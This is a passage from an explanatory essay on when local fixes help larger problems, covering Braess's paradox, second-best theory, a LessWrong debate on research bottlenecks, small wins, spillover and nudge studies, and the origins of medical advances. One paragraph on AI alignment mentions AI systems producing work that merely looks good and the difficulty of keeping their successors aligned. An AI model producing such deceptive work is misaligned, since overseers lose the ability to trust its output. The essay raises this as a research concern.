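Work on the first part would become more valuable, though, if another team solved the third part completely. Making the first part certain would then raise the project's chance of success from 81% to 90%, a gain of nine points, whereas the same work now gains less than half a point. The value of perfecting an easy part therefore depends largely on someone else solving the hard one.

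### A new road that slows everyone down

A fix can also do what its designer intended and still make the whole system worse. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a case in 1968, and later writers often illustrate it with the following figures.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow, and the time it takes in minutes is the number of cars on it divided by 100. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, 65 in all.

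Now the government builds a link from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others copy him, and traffic grows on both narrow roads. Once all 4,000 drivers have switched, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Nobody can do better alone, because a driver who goes back to a wide road needs 85 minutes. If they all agreed to ignore the link, each would save 15 minutes.

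Whether the link helps depends on the traffic. With 2,000 drivers, it cuts the journey from 55 minutes to 40. With 3,000 it makes no difference, and with 4,000 it makes the journey longer. An engineer who tested the link on a quiet day would correctly report that it worked, but would miss the delay it causes in heavy traffic.

Some evidence comes from real cities. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and congestion eased around 42nd Street in Manhattan when New York closed the street for a day in 1990. But both improvements may have had other causes. Seoul reorganised its buses at around the same time, and people sometimes stop making a journey when a road closes. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, for example, the other bridges carried more cars, but the total number crossing fell.

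Steinberg and Zangwill showed in 1983 that, under their assumptions, a random new route is about as likely to produce the paradox as not. But if travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new road can increase drivers' total travel time by at most a third.

The planner in Braess's example mistakenly judges the link by how much time it would save one driver if everyone else kept their current routes. Planners can make the same mistake wherever people change what they do in response to a fix.

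### The theory of the second best

In economics, correcting one fault can do harm because other faults remain. An economy is fully efficient only if it meets many conditions at once, such as the price of each good being equal to the cost of making one more unit of it. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if the government can't fix one violation of these conditions, fixing another may leave people worse off.

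Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, revisits an example from the original paper on the theory. A small country makes one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z, at fixed prices. Free trade would be best. With tariffs on both imports, people buy too much X and too little Y and Z. If the tariff on Z has to stay, the best tariff on Y depends on how people use the goods.

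- If Y goes with Z, as ink goes with printers, cheap Y leads people to buy more Z, which partly makes up for the tariff on Z. The government should remove the tariff on Y and even subsidise it.
- If Y goes with X, as butter goes with bread, cheap Y leads people to buy still more X, which they already buy too much of. The best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z.
- If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff on Y lies somewhere between zero and the tariff on Z.

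Lipsey also gives a formula for a country whose people spend a third of their income on each good. If the tariffs multiply the prices of Y and Z by *i* and *j*, people's welfare is proportional to the cube root of *i*²*j*²/(*ij* + *i* + *j*)³. If both tariffs are 100%, so that *i* and *j* are 2, welfare is 94.5% of its level under free trade. Cutting the tariff on Y to 33% raises welfare to 96.1%, the highest it can reach while the tariff on Z stays at 100%. Abolishing the tariff on Y gives 95.2%, which is better than leaving it at 100% but worse than cutting it to 33%.

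All of this assumes that the parts affect one another. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that the problem disappears where two parts of an economy are separate. Lipsey agrees, but he knows of few cases, if any, in which anyone has demonstrated such separation. An economy that is only nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, would still have a weaker form of the problem. The economist Arnold Harberger thought that a typical policy affects few of the activities that already have something wrong with them, so an adviser could keep track of the side effects. Lipsey thinks that close to 100% of activities have something wrong with them. He admits this is a judgement, and says anyone who claims the side effects are small needs evidence for each case.

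Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a government with no idea how the goods interact should follow the ideal rule anyway. He assumed that each further step away from the ideal does more damage than the last. A step in the wrong direction would then reduce welfare more than a step in the right direction would raise it, so guessing would do harm on average. Lipsey replies that damage doesn't always grow in this way. In the three-good country, the harm from a rising tariff grows faster at first but later levels off, because no finite tariff can reduce welfare to zero. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey again insists that the effect of a single policy change depends on its context.

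Lipsey still recommends small reforms, so long as someone who knows the particular case designs them. This is easier when the aim is narrow and the main side effects are measurable, as when a government wants to cut a pollutant by a given amount as cheaply as it can. But he rejects the general rule that removing a fault always helps.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the mathematics applies to many subjects besides economics, but that its implications in each are more specific than people usually suppose. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the theorem's proof requires features that trade off against one another and aren't separable, and that the best attainable state may still share some features with the ideal. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for interactions before fixing something, but it gives no reason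 to expect harm where there are no interactions.

### Seven friends plan a drive

In these examples, somebody knows all the parts and how they combine. A researcher facing an unsolved problem doesn't, and John Wentworth bases his argument on this ignorance in *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Wentworth tells a story about seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles, in the days before online maps. Alice works on the central question of which main road to take. She eventually chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland, but this takes her a while, and in the meantime the others try to be useful.

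One friend plans a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo because San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles. Another finds a petrol station in Paso Robles, roughly halfway. Both places are near the coast, so this work is useless once Alice has chosen the inland road. A third friend starts from the car park and looks for roads that go south. This is also useless, because the fastest route first goes east to the interstate. A fourth works backwards from the hotel and does little better.

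The two remaining friends do help. One buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. The other looks at the map and notices that only a couple of easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles, one on Interstate 5 and one near the coast on Route 1. She works out how to get to the hotel from each, so the last stretch is already planned when Alice announces her choice.

Wentworth argues that a modest contribution is, in one respect, harder to make than a central one. Whoever solves the bottleneck needn't worry much about whether the solution suits the other parts of the problem, because it is easier to redo those than to find another solution to the bottleneck. Whoever works on another part has to produce something compatible with the bottleneck's solution without knowing what that will be. If the result doesn't fit, it contributes nothing to the larger problem, even if it is good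 in itself.

He therefore recommends robust solutions like the one from the friend with the mountain passes, which stay useful however people solve the rest of the large problem. Snacks are robust because they have nothing to do with the route. The friend's directions are robust because nearly all the possible routes come together at the passes, so she needed only two sets of directions instead of dozens.

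Choosing the right subproblems is usually harder than it looks in the story. Anyone with a map of California can find the mountain passes, but a researcher working on an unsolved problem may have no such map. One reader asked Wentworth how to choose robust subproblems systematically, and another could only point to some of Wentworth's other essays.

The story also assumes that there is one bottleneck, that Alice will solve it, and that nothing the others learn can help her. A reader compared research to driving with a map that shows the roads but not where they connect. People have to drive down each road to find out. Someone who reaches a dead end saves the others a trip, even though the people who find the connecting roads get nearly all the credit. If the friend who looked at the coast had reported that the road there was slow, Alice might have settled on Interstate 5 sooner.

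The forum editor who recommended the essay thought it the clearest explanation he had seen of bottlenecks and of what can help around them. But he noted that Wentworth assumed, without arguing for it, that a field has one central bottleneck that matters far more than everything else. Much of the discussion under the essay is about that assumption.

### Fields in which small improvements multiply

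Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that many fields don't work this way. He argued that in medicine, mechanical engineering, education and computer chess, most of the work is making individual components slightly better, and the components work together without complicated interactions. Another of his examples was developing more capable AI systems, where the parts are mostly independent and their effects multiply.

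If that is right, ten separate improvements of 10% each multiply to make the whole about 2.6 times as good. Their order doesn't matter, and no part is the bottleneck, because a 10% gain in any part improves the whole by 10%.

The chance of success in the three-part project above was also a product of its parts' chances, but one part mattered far more than the others because the parts had different amounts of room to improve. A chance of 0.9 can rise by a ninth at most, whereas a chance of 0.05 can rise twentyfold. A component's performance is often far from any limit. So Greenblatt's argument is strongest when every part has plenty of room to improve, and it weakens as some parts approach their limits.

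Wentworth answered that his assumption is basically always true, and that the fields on Greenblatt's list have already had their big central problems solved, so only small improvements are left. He added that if a field's present methods can't solve a problem, that makes it a central problem, and small improvements to those methods are unlikely to carry over to whatever eventually solves it. Greenblatt thought progress was more continuous than this.

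Wentworth's answer may make his claim impossible to refute. If a field in which small steps work counts as one whose central problem is solved, no such field can be a counterexample. The claim is useful only if there is some way to tell beforehand whether the central problem is still open. But his point about changes of method can be checked against computer chess, which has been through one. In 2020 the programmers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, added a small neural network to judge positions, and they later removed the hand-written rules that had done this. Years of work on those rules lost most of its value. The part of the program that searches through possible moves stayed, and so did much of the work on it. This suggests that a change of method destroys the value of only some components.

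A mechanical engineer in the discussion partly agreed with Wentworth. He said that when engineers develop something new, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements, such as which instruments the robot has to hold and how far it has to move. If those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In standardised work, such as heating and ventilation, engineers already know the requirements, and the remaining work may be many small problems.

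The engineer also said that the bottleneck in robotics has moved over the years, from gearboxes to perhaps motor power or processor speed, and now mostly to machine vision and batteries. Once a part is good enough, people keep making minor improvements to it, but it no longer holds the field back. If this is typical, Wentworth and Greenblatt may be describing different stages of the same process. It would also mean that a list of fields can't settle the matter, since the answer for each field depends on the date.

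Both men were mainly interested in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth is sure that alignment researchers will need new methods before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that most current work won't be useful after that change. Greenblatt doubts that the new methods are needed before AI systems can take over the research. Wentworth replied that handing over the research would be safe only if people could already recognise work that merely looks good, and could ensure that the systems' more powerful successors stay aligned. He regards those as the central problems.

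### Betting on a likely route

Another reader objected that a friend doesn't need to know which road Alice will choose. If the friend thinks there is a 65% chance that Alice will take Interstate 5, she can plan for that and accept the risk.

Suppose a petrol station is worth 10 to the group if it is on the right road and nothing otherwise, while snacks are worth 5 on any road. The petrol station on Interstate 5 has an expected value of 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, so it is the better choice, despite a 35% chance that the work will be wasted. If there were twenty equally likely roads, a station on one of them would have an expected value of 0.5, and the friend should buy snacks. In general, she should bet on a route when its probability exceeds the value of the robust solution (the snacks) divided by the value of the specific one (the station on the right road), which here is 5/10, or 50%.

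Wentworth agreed. He wrote that someone who knows enough to give one route a 65% chance can go ahead, and that the difficult case is when nobody knows what the options are. This is a substantial concession, because it makes his advice depend on how much the researcher knows. It also leaves room for overconfidence. If the friend's 65% should have been 30%, the petrol station was worth only 3 and she should have bought the snacks.

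A related objection is that robustness is only one part of a project's expected value. Suppose one project has a 20% chance of fitting the final solution and would then be worth 100, while another has an 80% chance and would be worth 10. The first has an expected value of 20 and the second 8. The reader who raised this objection distinguished such gambles from obscure research that people defend only by mentioning penicillin. He also feared that if everyone aimed for robustness, most people would end up doing safe but minor tasks, such as buying snacks.

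A narrow solution may also be easier to find. Many problems in computer science have no known fast general method, but researchers often make progress by assuming extra structure that holds in the cases they care about. In a discussion of how likely a piece of work should be to fit before it is worth a person's time, another reader guessed 20% for a field with a few central problems and a huge range of possible solutions, and 1% for a field of many small problems. The same reader proposed a sensible way to compare two projects. If one is five times less likely to fit, it should be more than five times as good on tractability and usefulness combined.

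### Buying time

A stopgap doesn't have to fit the final solution. One reader proposed two more friends for Wentworth's story. The Time Buyer looks for measures that may fail against the hardest version of the problem but can hold off disaster until Alice has finished. The Trip Canceller tries to persuade everyone to give up the trip, or at least postpone it.

Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a bottleneck, and disaster will strike in five years if they don't. Their chance of finishing in time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A stopgap that delays the disaster by three years raises this to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The stopgap adds 16 percentage points even though it contributes nothing to the solution itself and nobody will need it afterwards.

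This is a serious gap in Wentworth's argument if he means it to cover every kind of small contribution. Bed nets, for instance, don't have to be compatible with a future malaria vaccine. But the calculation works only if someone is using the extra time. If the yearly chance of a solution is zero, a three-year delay is worth only those three years. If the stopgap leads people to relax, so that the yearly chance falls from 10% to 6%, the chance over eight years is about 39%, slightly lower than it was without the stopgap.

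### Can anyone tell in advance what will be useful?

Kaj Sotala, another reader, defended work that will probably turn out to be worthless. He argued that it may be reasonable for many people to work on such problems even if most of them get nowhere, because nobody can tell beforehand which pieces will be useful. When he has a hypothesis, he is often glad that somebody once studied a seemingly insignificant question that bears on it.

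Suppose 100 people each work on a different problem, and each has an independent 2% chance of producing something decisive. Any one of them will most likely fail, but there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. If each person's chance is only 0.02%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 2%. Sotala's argument therefore depends on individual chances being small but not negligible, and he and Wentworth disagree about whether they are.

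Wentworth replied that prediction is hard but that people aren't completely ignorant. He believes that much research, including work people devote their lives to, is predictably worthless, and robustness is the main test he knows for spotting it. He also claimed that the results that turn out to matter to others in unexpected ways are systematically the robust ones. He suspected that people argue the opposite because they want to believe their own research is valuable, though he didn't accuse Sotala in particular of this.

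Sotala granted that this is probably often true, but he worried about a bias in the other direction. In the circles he and Wentworth belong to, everyone seems to want to solve the key bottleneck or unite several disciplines, and few people want to collect the facts that such work depends on. In his simple model, a given number of useful observations can support only a certain number of theoretical discoveries. Once there are enough theorists to make all of them, another theorist mostly competes for the credit, and science would gain more from another observer. Sotala said he didn't know whether there are too many theorists.

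Another reader asked ironically whether robustness would have picked out the mould that stopped bacteria from growing in a dish, or the photographic film that fogged for no obvious reason. The first led to penicillin and the second to the discovery of radioactivity. These examples count against robustness as a test for choosing problems, but not against Wentworth's claim about which results turn out to matter. Penicillin works against many kinds of bacteria in many kinds of patient, so it is robust in the ordinary sense. But nobody could have known this when they first saw the mould, and the same was true of the repeats behind CRISPR. People often discover that a result is robust only after they have it, so researchers often have to choose problems without knowing this.

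The test seems to work best for tools of observation and measurement. One reader suggested that such tools nearly always prove useful, and gave the example of the microscope, whose importance to medicine hardly anyone would have predicted. Even so, it is easy to see in advance why a way to look at small things might help whatever the answer turns out to be. For most other kinds of work, the test can at least rule things out. The friend who chose a petrol station in Paso Robles could have worked out in a minute whether it would still be useful if the group took an inland road.

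### Which structures favour which side

Whether a local fix helps depends a good deal on whether the overall result behaves like a sum, a product or a minimum. If a charity wants to protect as many children as possible from malaria, the result is close to a sum. Nets for one village protect the children there whatever happens in the next village, so local fixes clearly help. In a product, such as the fields on Greenblatt's list, a fix also helps, in proportion to the improvement it makes, unless another part is close to zero.

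Local fixes help least when the whole is only as good as its weakest part. The sea comes over a sea wall at its lowest point, so raising any other stretch doesn't make the town any safer until someone raises the lowest one. The three-part project is nearly as bad, since perfecting two of its parts adds less than one percentage point.

In each of these structures, a fix is at worst useless. Where the parts interact, as on Braess's roads and in Lipsey's economy, a fix can do harm, and nobody can judge it without studying the rest of the system. Wentworth's argument applies to another situation, where a fix will be useful only as part of a complete solution and nobody can say what that solution will look like. He is probably right that most work on such fixes will be useless. His argument is much weaker where a researcher can name the likely routes to a solution, or where the fix is valuable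 on its own while others work on the bottleneck.

Large problems often combine several of these structures. The number of children protected by nets is a sum, but eliminating malaria from a country is closer to a minimum, since one infected district can reinfect the rest. Handing out more nets in a district already free of malaria does almost nothing for elimination, while the same nets might complete it if they went to the last infected district.

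## Does a small success lead people on to the larger problem, or let them stop?

Success on a small problem can make people do less about the larger one, or more, and this effect can matter more than the direct benefit of the solution. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had millions of malaria cases a year before spraying began in the 1940s, and in 1963 health officials recorded 17. The government stopped spraying soon afterwards, and by the end of the decade hundreds of thousands of people a year were catching the disease again. Italy's earlier success against malaria, however, had encouraged a worldwide campaign.

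### Weick's argument for small wins

In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick argued that people often fail to solve social problems because they describe them as huge. He started from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a rule of thumb that as arousal (how alert or agitated someone is) rises, people perform a task better up to a point and then worse, with that point coming sooner for harder tasks. Very agitated people notice fewer clues, fall back on whatever they learned first, and treat new situations like old ones. They may still do well if they have a well-practised response, but probably not if they still have to work out what is wrong.

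Weick therefore thought people could reasonably call a problem serious when they know what to do about it. When they don't, he thought they should treat it as a "mere problem" and look for a small win, meaning a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance. They then lose little if they fail, the task looks manageable, and they can see that they have the skills for it. A small win can also help people who have given up. The community organiser Saul Alinsky once persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood group to picket for the return of an infant medical service, knowing that the authorities would grant it if anyone asked. The group got the service, and its members were ready to act again.

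According to Weick, a win also changes the situation. New allies bring their own solutions, opponents change their habits, and resources flow to winners, so people can often see a solvable problem they hadn't noticed. They also learn where the resistance is. Campaigners against sexist language, for example, found their opponents less formidable than they had expected. And a finished win stays in place when work is interrupted, as the finished assemblies of Simon's watchmaker do.

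Weick did not think anyone could plan a series of such wins. Each one changes the conditions for the next, and the next solvable problem is seldom the next logical step. Small wins are usually scattered, with little in common except a general direction. People may later describe them as steady progress towards a goal, but Weick warned against mistaking that description for a plan. His advice is therefore less useful to a researcher choosing a subproblem, because he gives reasons to expect that a win will lead to something else, but not that it will lead to the next part of the large problem.

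### Water pollution and rayon

One of Weick's cases is the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He set most of that aside to concentrate on water pollution, where an obscure law about 80 years old let him act against cities. In the account Weick quotes, Ruckelshaus announced five lawsuits against major American cities on the agency's first day. The cases were well prepared, progress came quickly, and a long series of successes followed.

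The economist Samuel Hollander studied the cost of making viscose rayon at five DuPont plants between 1929 and 1960. At the Old Hickory plant, the cost fell by about two thirds, from 53.51 cents a pound in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Changes in technique accounted for roughly three quarters of the savings across the plants, and most of these changes were minor, such as adding forklift trucks. Minor changes accounted for 79% to 100% of the reduction at four plants and 46% at the fifth, which was new and made a new product. The improvements came from people who knew the process well.

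But ten to fifteen years after a major change, hardly any new minor improvements were appearing, so the small changes may have depended on earlier big ones. Weick left that possibility for further research. It would fit Wentworth's view that small improvements work best in fields where somebody has already solved the central problem.

Neither case is good evidence for Weick's psychological claim. The savings at DuPont would have added up whether or not they encouraged anyone. The EPA story comes from an unpublished manuscript by the management writer Tom Peters. The agency also had other advantages, since public concern about pollution was high and a far-reaching Clean Air Act became law in the month it opened. Weick doesn't compare the EPA with a similar agency that tried to do everything at once.

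His other examples are also illustrations, and at least one is wrong. He describes a strike by the Apollo 13 astronauts in December 1973, but Apollo 13 flew in 1970. The crew he had in mind was on the Skylab space station, and its members later denied going on strike. He also contrasts the success of campaigns against sexist language with the failure of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equality of the sexes in the US Constitution. This suggests that the small win was easier to get, but also that it did not lead to the large one.

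Weick admitted that his explanation, which is based on arousal, might be unnecessary. Someone who can't cure cancer may calmly decide to make dying patients more comfortable. He preferred his explanation because people argue about social problems in emotional conditions, but he didn't test it against the alternative.

### Progress as a reason to stop

Experiments on personal goals give some reason to doubt that a small success leads people on to the larger problem. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, report four studies in which people who felt they had made progress towards a goal became more willing to act against it. In one, dieters marked on a scale how far they were from their ideal weight. The scale ended at 5 pounds for some and at 25 for others, so the same gap looked smaller on the longer scale. The dieters then chose between an apple and a chocolate bar. The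 chocolate was chosen by 85% of those given the longer scale and 58% of those given the shorter one.

In 2006 Ayelet Fishbach, Ravi Dhar and Ying Zhang studied when success at one subgoal makes people more likely to pursue another. Suppose someone who wants to be healthy has just finished a workout. She can conclude that she has made progress and doesn't need to worry about dinner, or that she cares about her health and should eat well too. In their experiments, people who focused on the success tended to treat a further step as a substitute for the one they had taken. When people were thinking about the larger goal, the same success made them more interested in the further step.

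This plausibly explains how success can have opposite effects. But these were short experiments, largely with students, and choosing a snack is very different from spending ten years on a disease. A person can also resume a diet the next morning, whereas a government that closes a malaria programme loses trained staff.

### One green act and the next

Environmental psychologists have tested the question on a larger scale. They use "spillover" to mean the effect of one action on a person's willingness to take others, not the use of a result on another problem. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 effects from 22 studies. In each study, researchers changed one behaviour, such as saving energy at home, and measured at least one other, such as saving water.

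Getting people to do one good thing slightly strengthened their intention to do another, but hardly changed whether they did it. The average effect on intentions was 0.17 standard deviations, which means that a random person whose first behaviour the researchers had changed would have a stronger intention than a random person from the comparison group about 55% of the time. The average effect was −0.03 on actual behaviour and −0.01 on support for environmental policies.

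In *More green than gray?*, Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) updated the analysis of intentions and behaviour with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. They estimated an effect of 0.15 on intentions (95% range −0.01 to 0.31) and 0.01 on behaviour (95% range −0.13 to 0.16). They judged the evidence for no effect on behaviour to be strong.

An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. In an experiment on 154 apartments that Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues published in 2013, residents who received weekly reports on their water use cut it by about 6% but used 5.6% more electricity than other residents. A common explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel that a good deed entitles them to a lapse. But Geiger and colleagues note that several studies have cast doubt on whether that effect replicates.

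Maki and colleagues found positive spillover most often when the intervention appealed to people's own motivation and the two behaviours were similar. Geiger and colleagues found it most often when people had a choice, were given a reason to act, and were not offered money. These patterns fit the experiments on subgoals, since people who act to help the environment have a reason to continue, while people who act for a payment may stop when the payment ends. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the patterns don't prove that these features caused the spillover.

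### A nudge and a carbon tax

Even if small green acts don't change behaviour much, they may reduce support for larger measures. Raimi (2022) describes critics' fear that simple behavioural measures will draw attention and support away from climate policies. Even the best behavioural measures can achieve only a fraction of what a carbon tax or a limit on power-station emissions would.

For a time, this was mainly speculation. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler remarked that the only reference anyone gave for it was a newspaper article by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts that two of Loewenstein's colleagues, David Hagmann and Emily Ho, read the remark over lunch and wondered why nobody had tested the idea. The three then ran six studies.

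Participants imagined that they were policymakers. The policies on offer were a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and a green "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without restricting them. Under the nudge, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. In some studies, one group chose only whether to adopt the tax, while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied between participants.

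| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or before the nudge | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants | 72% | 63% |
| 399, told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| 402, told more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| 400, offered a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| 409 online participants | 61% | 43% |
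| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online participants | 70% | 60% |

In all seven comparisons with the green nudge, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available or came first. Three of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the combined effect was 0.30 standard deviations. The pension nudge made no difference to support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies.

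The last study points to a possible remedy. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who heard about the nudge without this information. Pointing out that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support to 73%. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80%. However, everyone who received either message had first considered the nudge, so the messages may have made the tax more popular regardless of the nudge.

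These studies are less relevant to small wins than they first appear, because no participant had achieved anything. In the study listed in the table with 409 participants, another 201 people considered both policies before choosing either, and 45% of them supported the tax, about the same as the 43% among people who had already decided on the nudge. The presence of a cheap alternative therefore seems to have caused most of the fall in support for the tax, with a sense of achievement adding little. The choices were also hypothetical, and we can't tell from a fall in support among online participants how much less likely a legislature is to pass a tax.

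### Fixing individuals or changing the rules

The psychologist Nick Chater and Loewenstein argue more broadly, in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), that behavioural scientists, themselves included, were wrong to look for cheap ways of improving individual choices when the main problem was the system. They distinguish the "i-frame", in which policymakers help individuals play a game better, from the "s-frame", in which policymakers change its rules.

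They also argue that individual fixes achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points, and selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. Even an effective nudge may do little for the large problem. In Switzerland, more than 85% of households stayed with a green electricity tariff when it was the default, but in the short run this mostly reallocates existing green energy among customers.

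Chater and Loewenstein also argue that individual fixes displace systemic ones. Besides the carbon tax studies, they cite an experiment in Japan by Seth Werfel. Households asked to report what they had done to save energy became less supportive of a carbon tax, especially those that reported more actions. This is closer to a test of small successes, because the households had actually done something. Chater and Loewenstein add that policymakers have limited time, and that corporations have long promoted individual fixes while lobbying against taxes and regulation. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, in *Costly Distractions*, similarly propose that the two approaches compete for attention even though governments could pursue both.

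The corporate campaigns show what companies hoped would happen, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that it happened. Chater and Loewenstein also cite the meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues as evidence for their view, but its average effect on policy support was −0.01, which is too small to suggest general displacement.

In one of the replies published with the article, Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with Thaler and later worked in the White House, said that he had never seen a nudge crowd out a larger policy, and that behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for nudges would not make a list of 100 reasons why systemic reform had failed in an area such as climate change. Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior officials had told them of such cases, and that they had never claimed crowding out was one of the main causes. Their argument still stands after that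 answer, but it is considerably more modest. We can't tell from either side's anecdotes how often nudges crowd out larger policies.

Another reply gave the example of Chile, where the law requires warning labels on foods high in salt, sugar or fat. The labels can help individuals choose, but they also identify the foods that shops can't sell in schools and companies can't advertise during children's television. Sales of sugary drinks and unhealthy food fell after these policies came in. The labels made a larger reform easier to carry out, much as a reliable blood test helps a malaria programme. But the labels and the restrictions were parts of the same law, so the case doesn't show that success with labels won support for the restrictions.

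Recent work has not settled the matter. In *Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support*, Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025) tested whether short interventions could raise support for a carbon price. Fifty-five research teams each designed a trial, with more than 20,000 American adults in all. One team had people write a letter to future generations and then measured how much they donated to a climate lobby. On average the interventions raised support very slightly, less than the teams had expected, and some reduced it. Unlike the carbon tax studies, the trials didn't test whether a minor policy displaces a major one, but their results suggest that support lost to crowding out may be hard to win back with a brief message.

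An experiment with 2,775 people in England, also published in 2025, came closer to testing displacement. A message about social norms made people more willing to choose vegetarian food, but the increase came from one subgroup, whose members gave less to environmental causes. The researchers used machine learning to identify the subgroup, so the result is worth checking in a new sample.

### When a success keeps people going

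Even a slight drop in the chance of a larger fix can outweigh the benefit of a small one. Suppose a carbon tax would do 50 times as much good as a green nudge. If adopting the nudge lowers the tax's chance of passing by more than 2 percentage points, the nudge does more harm than good. If it raises the chance by 2 points, its indirect benefit equals its direct one. The average effects in the meta-analyses are too uncertain, and too far removed from votes in a legislature, for us to know which to expect.

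The experiments suggest that a success is more likely to sustain effort when people were already working for the larger goal and still have it in mind afterwards. A success seems more likely to replace effort when people overestimate how much it achieved, or when the next step is expensive and they can use the success as an excuse to avoid it. Both problems apply to the carbon tax, which participants thought was more painful than the nudge and generally no more effective.

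Weick wanted people to think of a problem as smaller, while the carbon tax studies suggest reminding them how much remains. These approaches suit different situations. Weick was mainly concerned with people who don't know what to do. A team that is stuck may need a problem it can finish by Friday. Voters choosing between two policies already have a solution in front of them, and making the problem seem smaller could give them a reason to reject it. The same person may need a manageable task while working on a subproblem and an honest estimate of its contribution once it is solved.

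In Ceylon, the number of malaria cases was a poor measure of the remaining risk, because the mosquitoes were still there. A government that looked only at cases would have had little reason to keep paying for the work that kept them low.

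## How often has narrow research helped with larger problems?

CRISPR and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are famous because they worked. Measuring how often narrow work helps with something much larger requires counting the failures too. Medicine is the best field for such a count, because funders record the grants they award and regulators record the drugs they approve.

### Working back from ten medical advances

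In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, published a study of where ten major advances in heart and lung medicine had come from. Doctors had chosen the ten by vote, including open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With help from specialists, Comroe and Dripps worked out what doctors had needed to know before each advance was possible. They then went through about 4,000 scientific articles and judged 529 essential. In 41% of these, the scientists had no clinical aim.

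The drug heparin shows how narrow research can help with a larger problem. Surgeons use it to stop blood from clotting in a heart-lung machine. Jay McLean, a medical student, came across it in 1916 while looking for substances that make blood clot.

The 41% figure became a standard argument for funding research without asking what it is for. Decades later, the animal research advocates Speaking of Research were still defending the study in *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), after a critic attacked it in a panel discussion. One weakness of the study is that Comroe and Dripps already knew which advances had succeeded when they chose the essential articles, and another team might have chosen differently. In 2003 Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the exercise for the care of newborn babies. They put the share of basic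 research at between 2% and 21%, far below 41%, and concluded that the original study was not reliable.

Even a perfect version of the study could not give a success rate, because it starts from successes. Of the 529 essential articles, about 217 (41%) had no clinical aim. Comroe and Dripps would have found the same 41% whether scientists had published 2,170 articles without a clinical aim, of which one in ten turned out to be essential, or 2.17 million, of which one in 10,000 did.

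The 41% also doesn't show whether research with a clinical aim does better or worse than research without one, because that depends on what share of all articles had no clinical aim. If the share were 60%, an article without a clinical aim would be less than half as likely to prove essential as an article with one. If it were only 20%, an article without a clinical aim would be almost three times as likely to prove essential.

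Most histories of discovery have this bias, because people write about the mould that led to penicillin and rarely about the moulds that led nowhere. They can still show that something is possible and how it happened. Comroe and Dripps gave good reason to think that a funder who insists on a clinical aim will reject some work that doctors eventually need, though someone else might have done the same work a few years later.

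### Starting from the grants

A study can avoid this bias by starting from a list made before anyone knew the results. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research. They took 365,380 grants, nearly all that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007, and searched for patents that acknowledged a grant or cited an article it had paid for. A typical grant supports work that one team can expect to finish, so the results are fairly close to a success rate for small problems.

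| Outcome | Share of grants |
|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges the grant directly | 8.4% |
| A company's patent cites an article from the grant | 31% |
| A patent on a marketed drug acknowledges the grant directly | under 1% |
| A patent on a marketed drug cites an article from the grant | 5% |

The rate depends mostly on what counts as help. Nearly a third of grants helped if a company only has to have drawn on the work in some invention, but many patents belong to projects that later failed. If patients must be able to get a drug, the figure is 5%. Even then, the cited article may have contributed little, since applicants cite articles partly for legal reasons.

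In other ways, the count understates the influence of grants, because it leaves out the people they trained, the articles that influenced a patent only through other articles, and changes in medical practice that nobody patents. It also covers only applications that the NIH funded, so the rate for all proposed ideas could be quite different.

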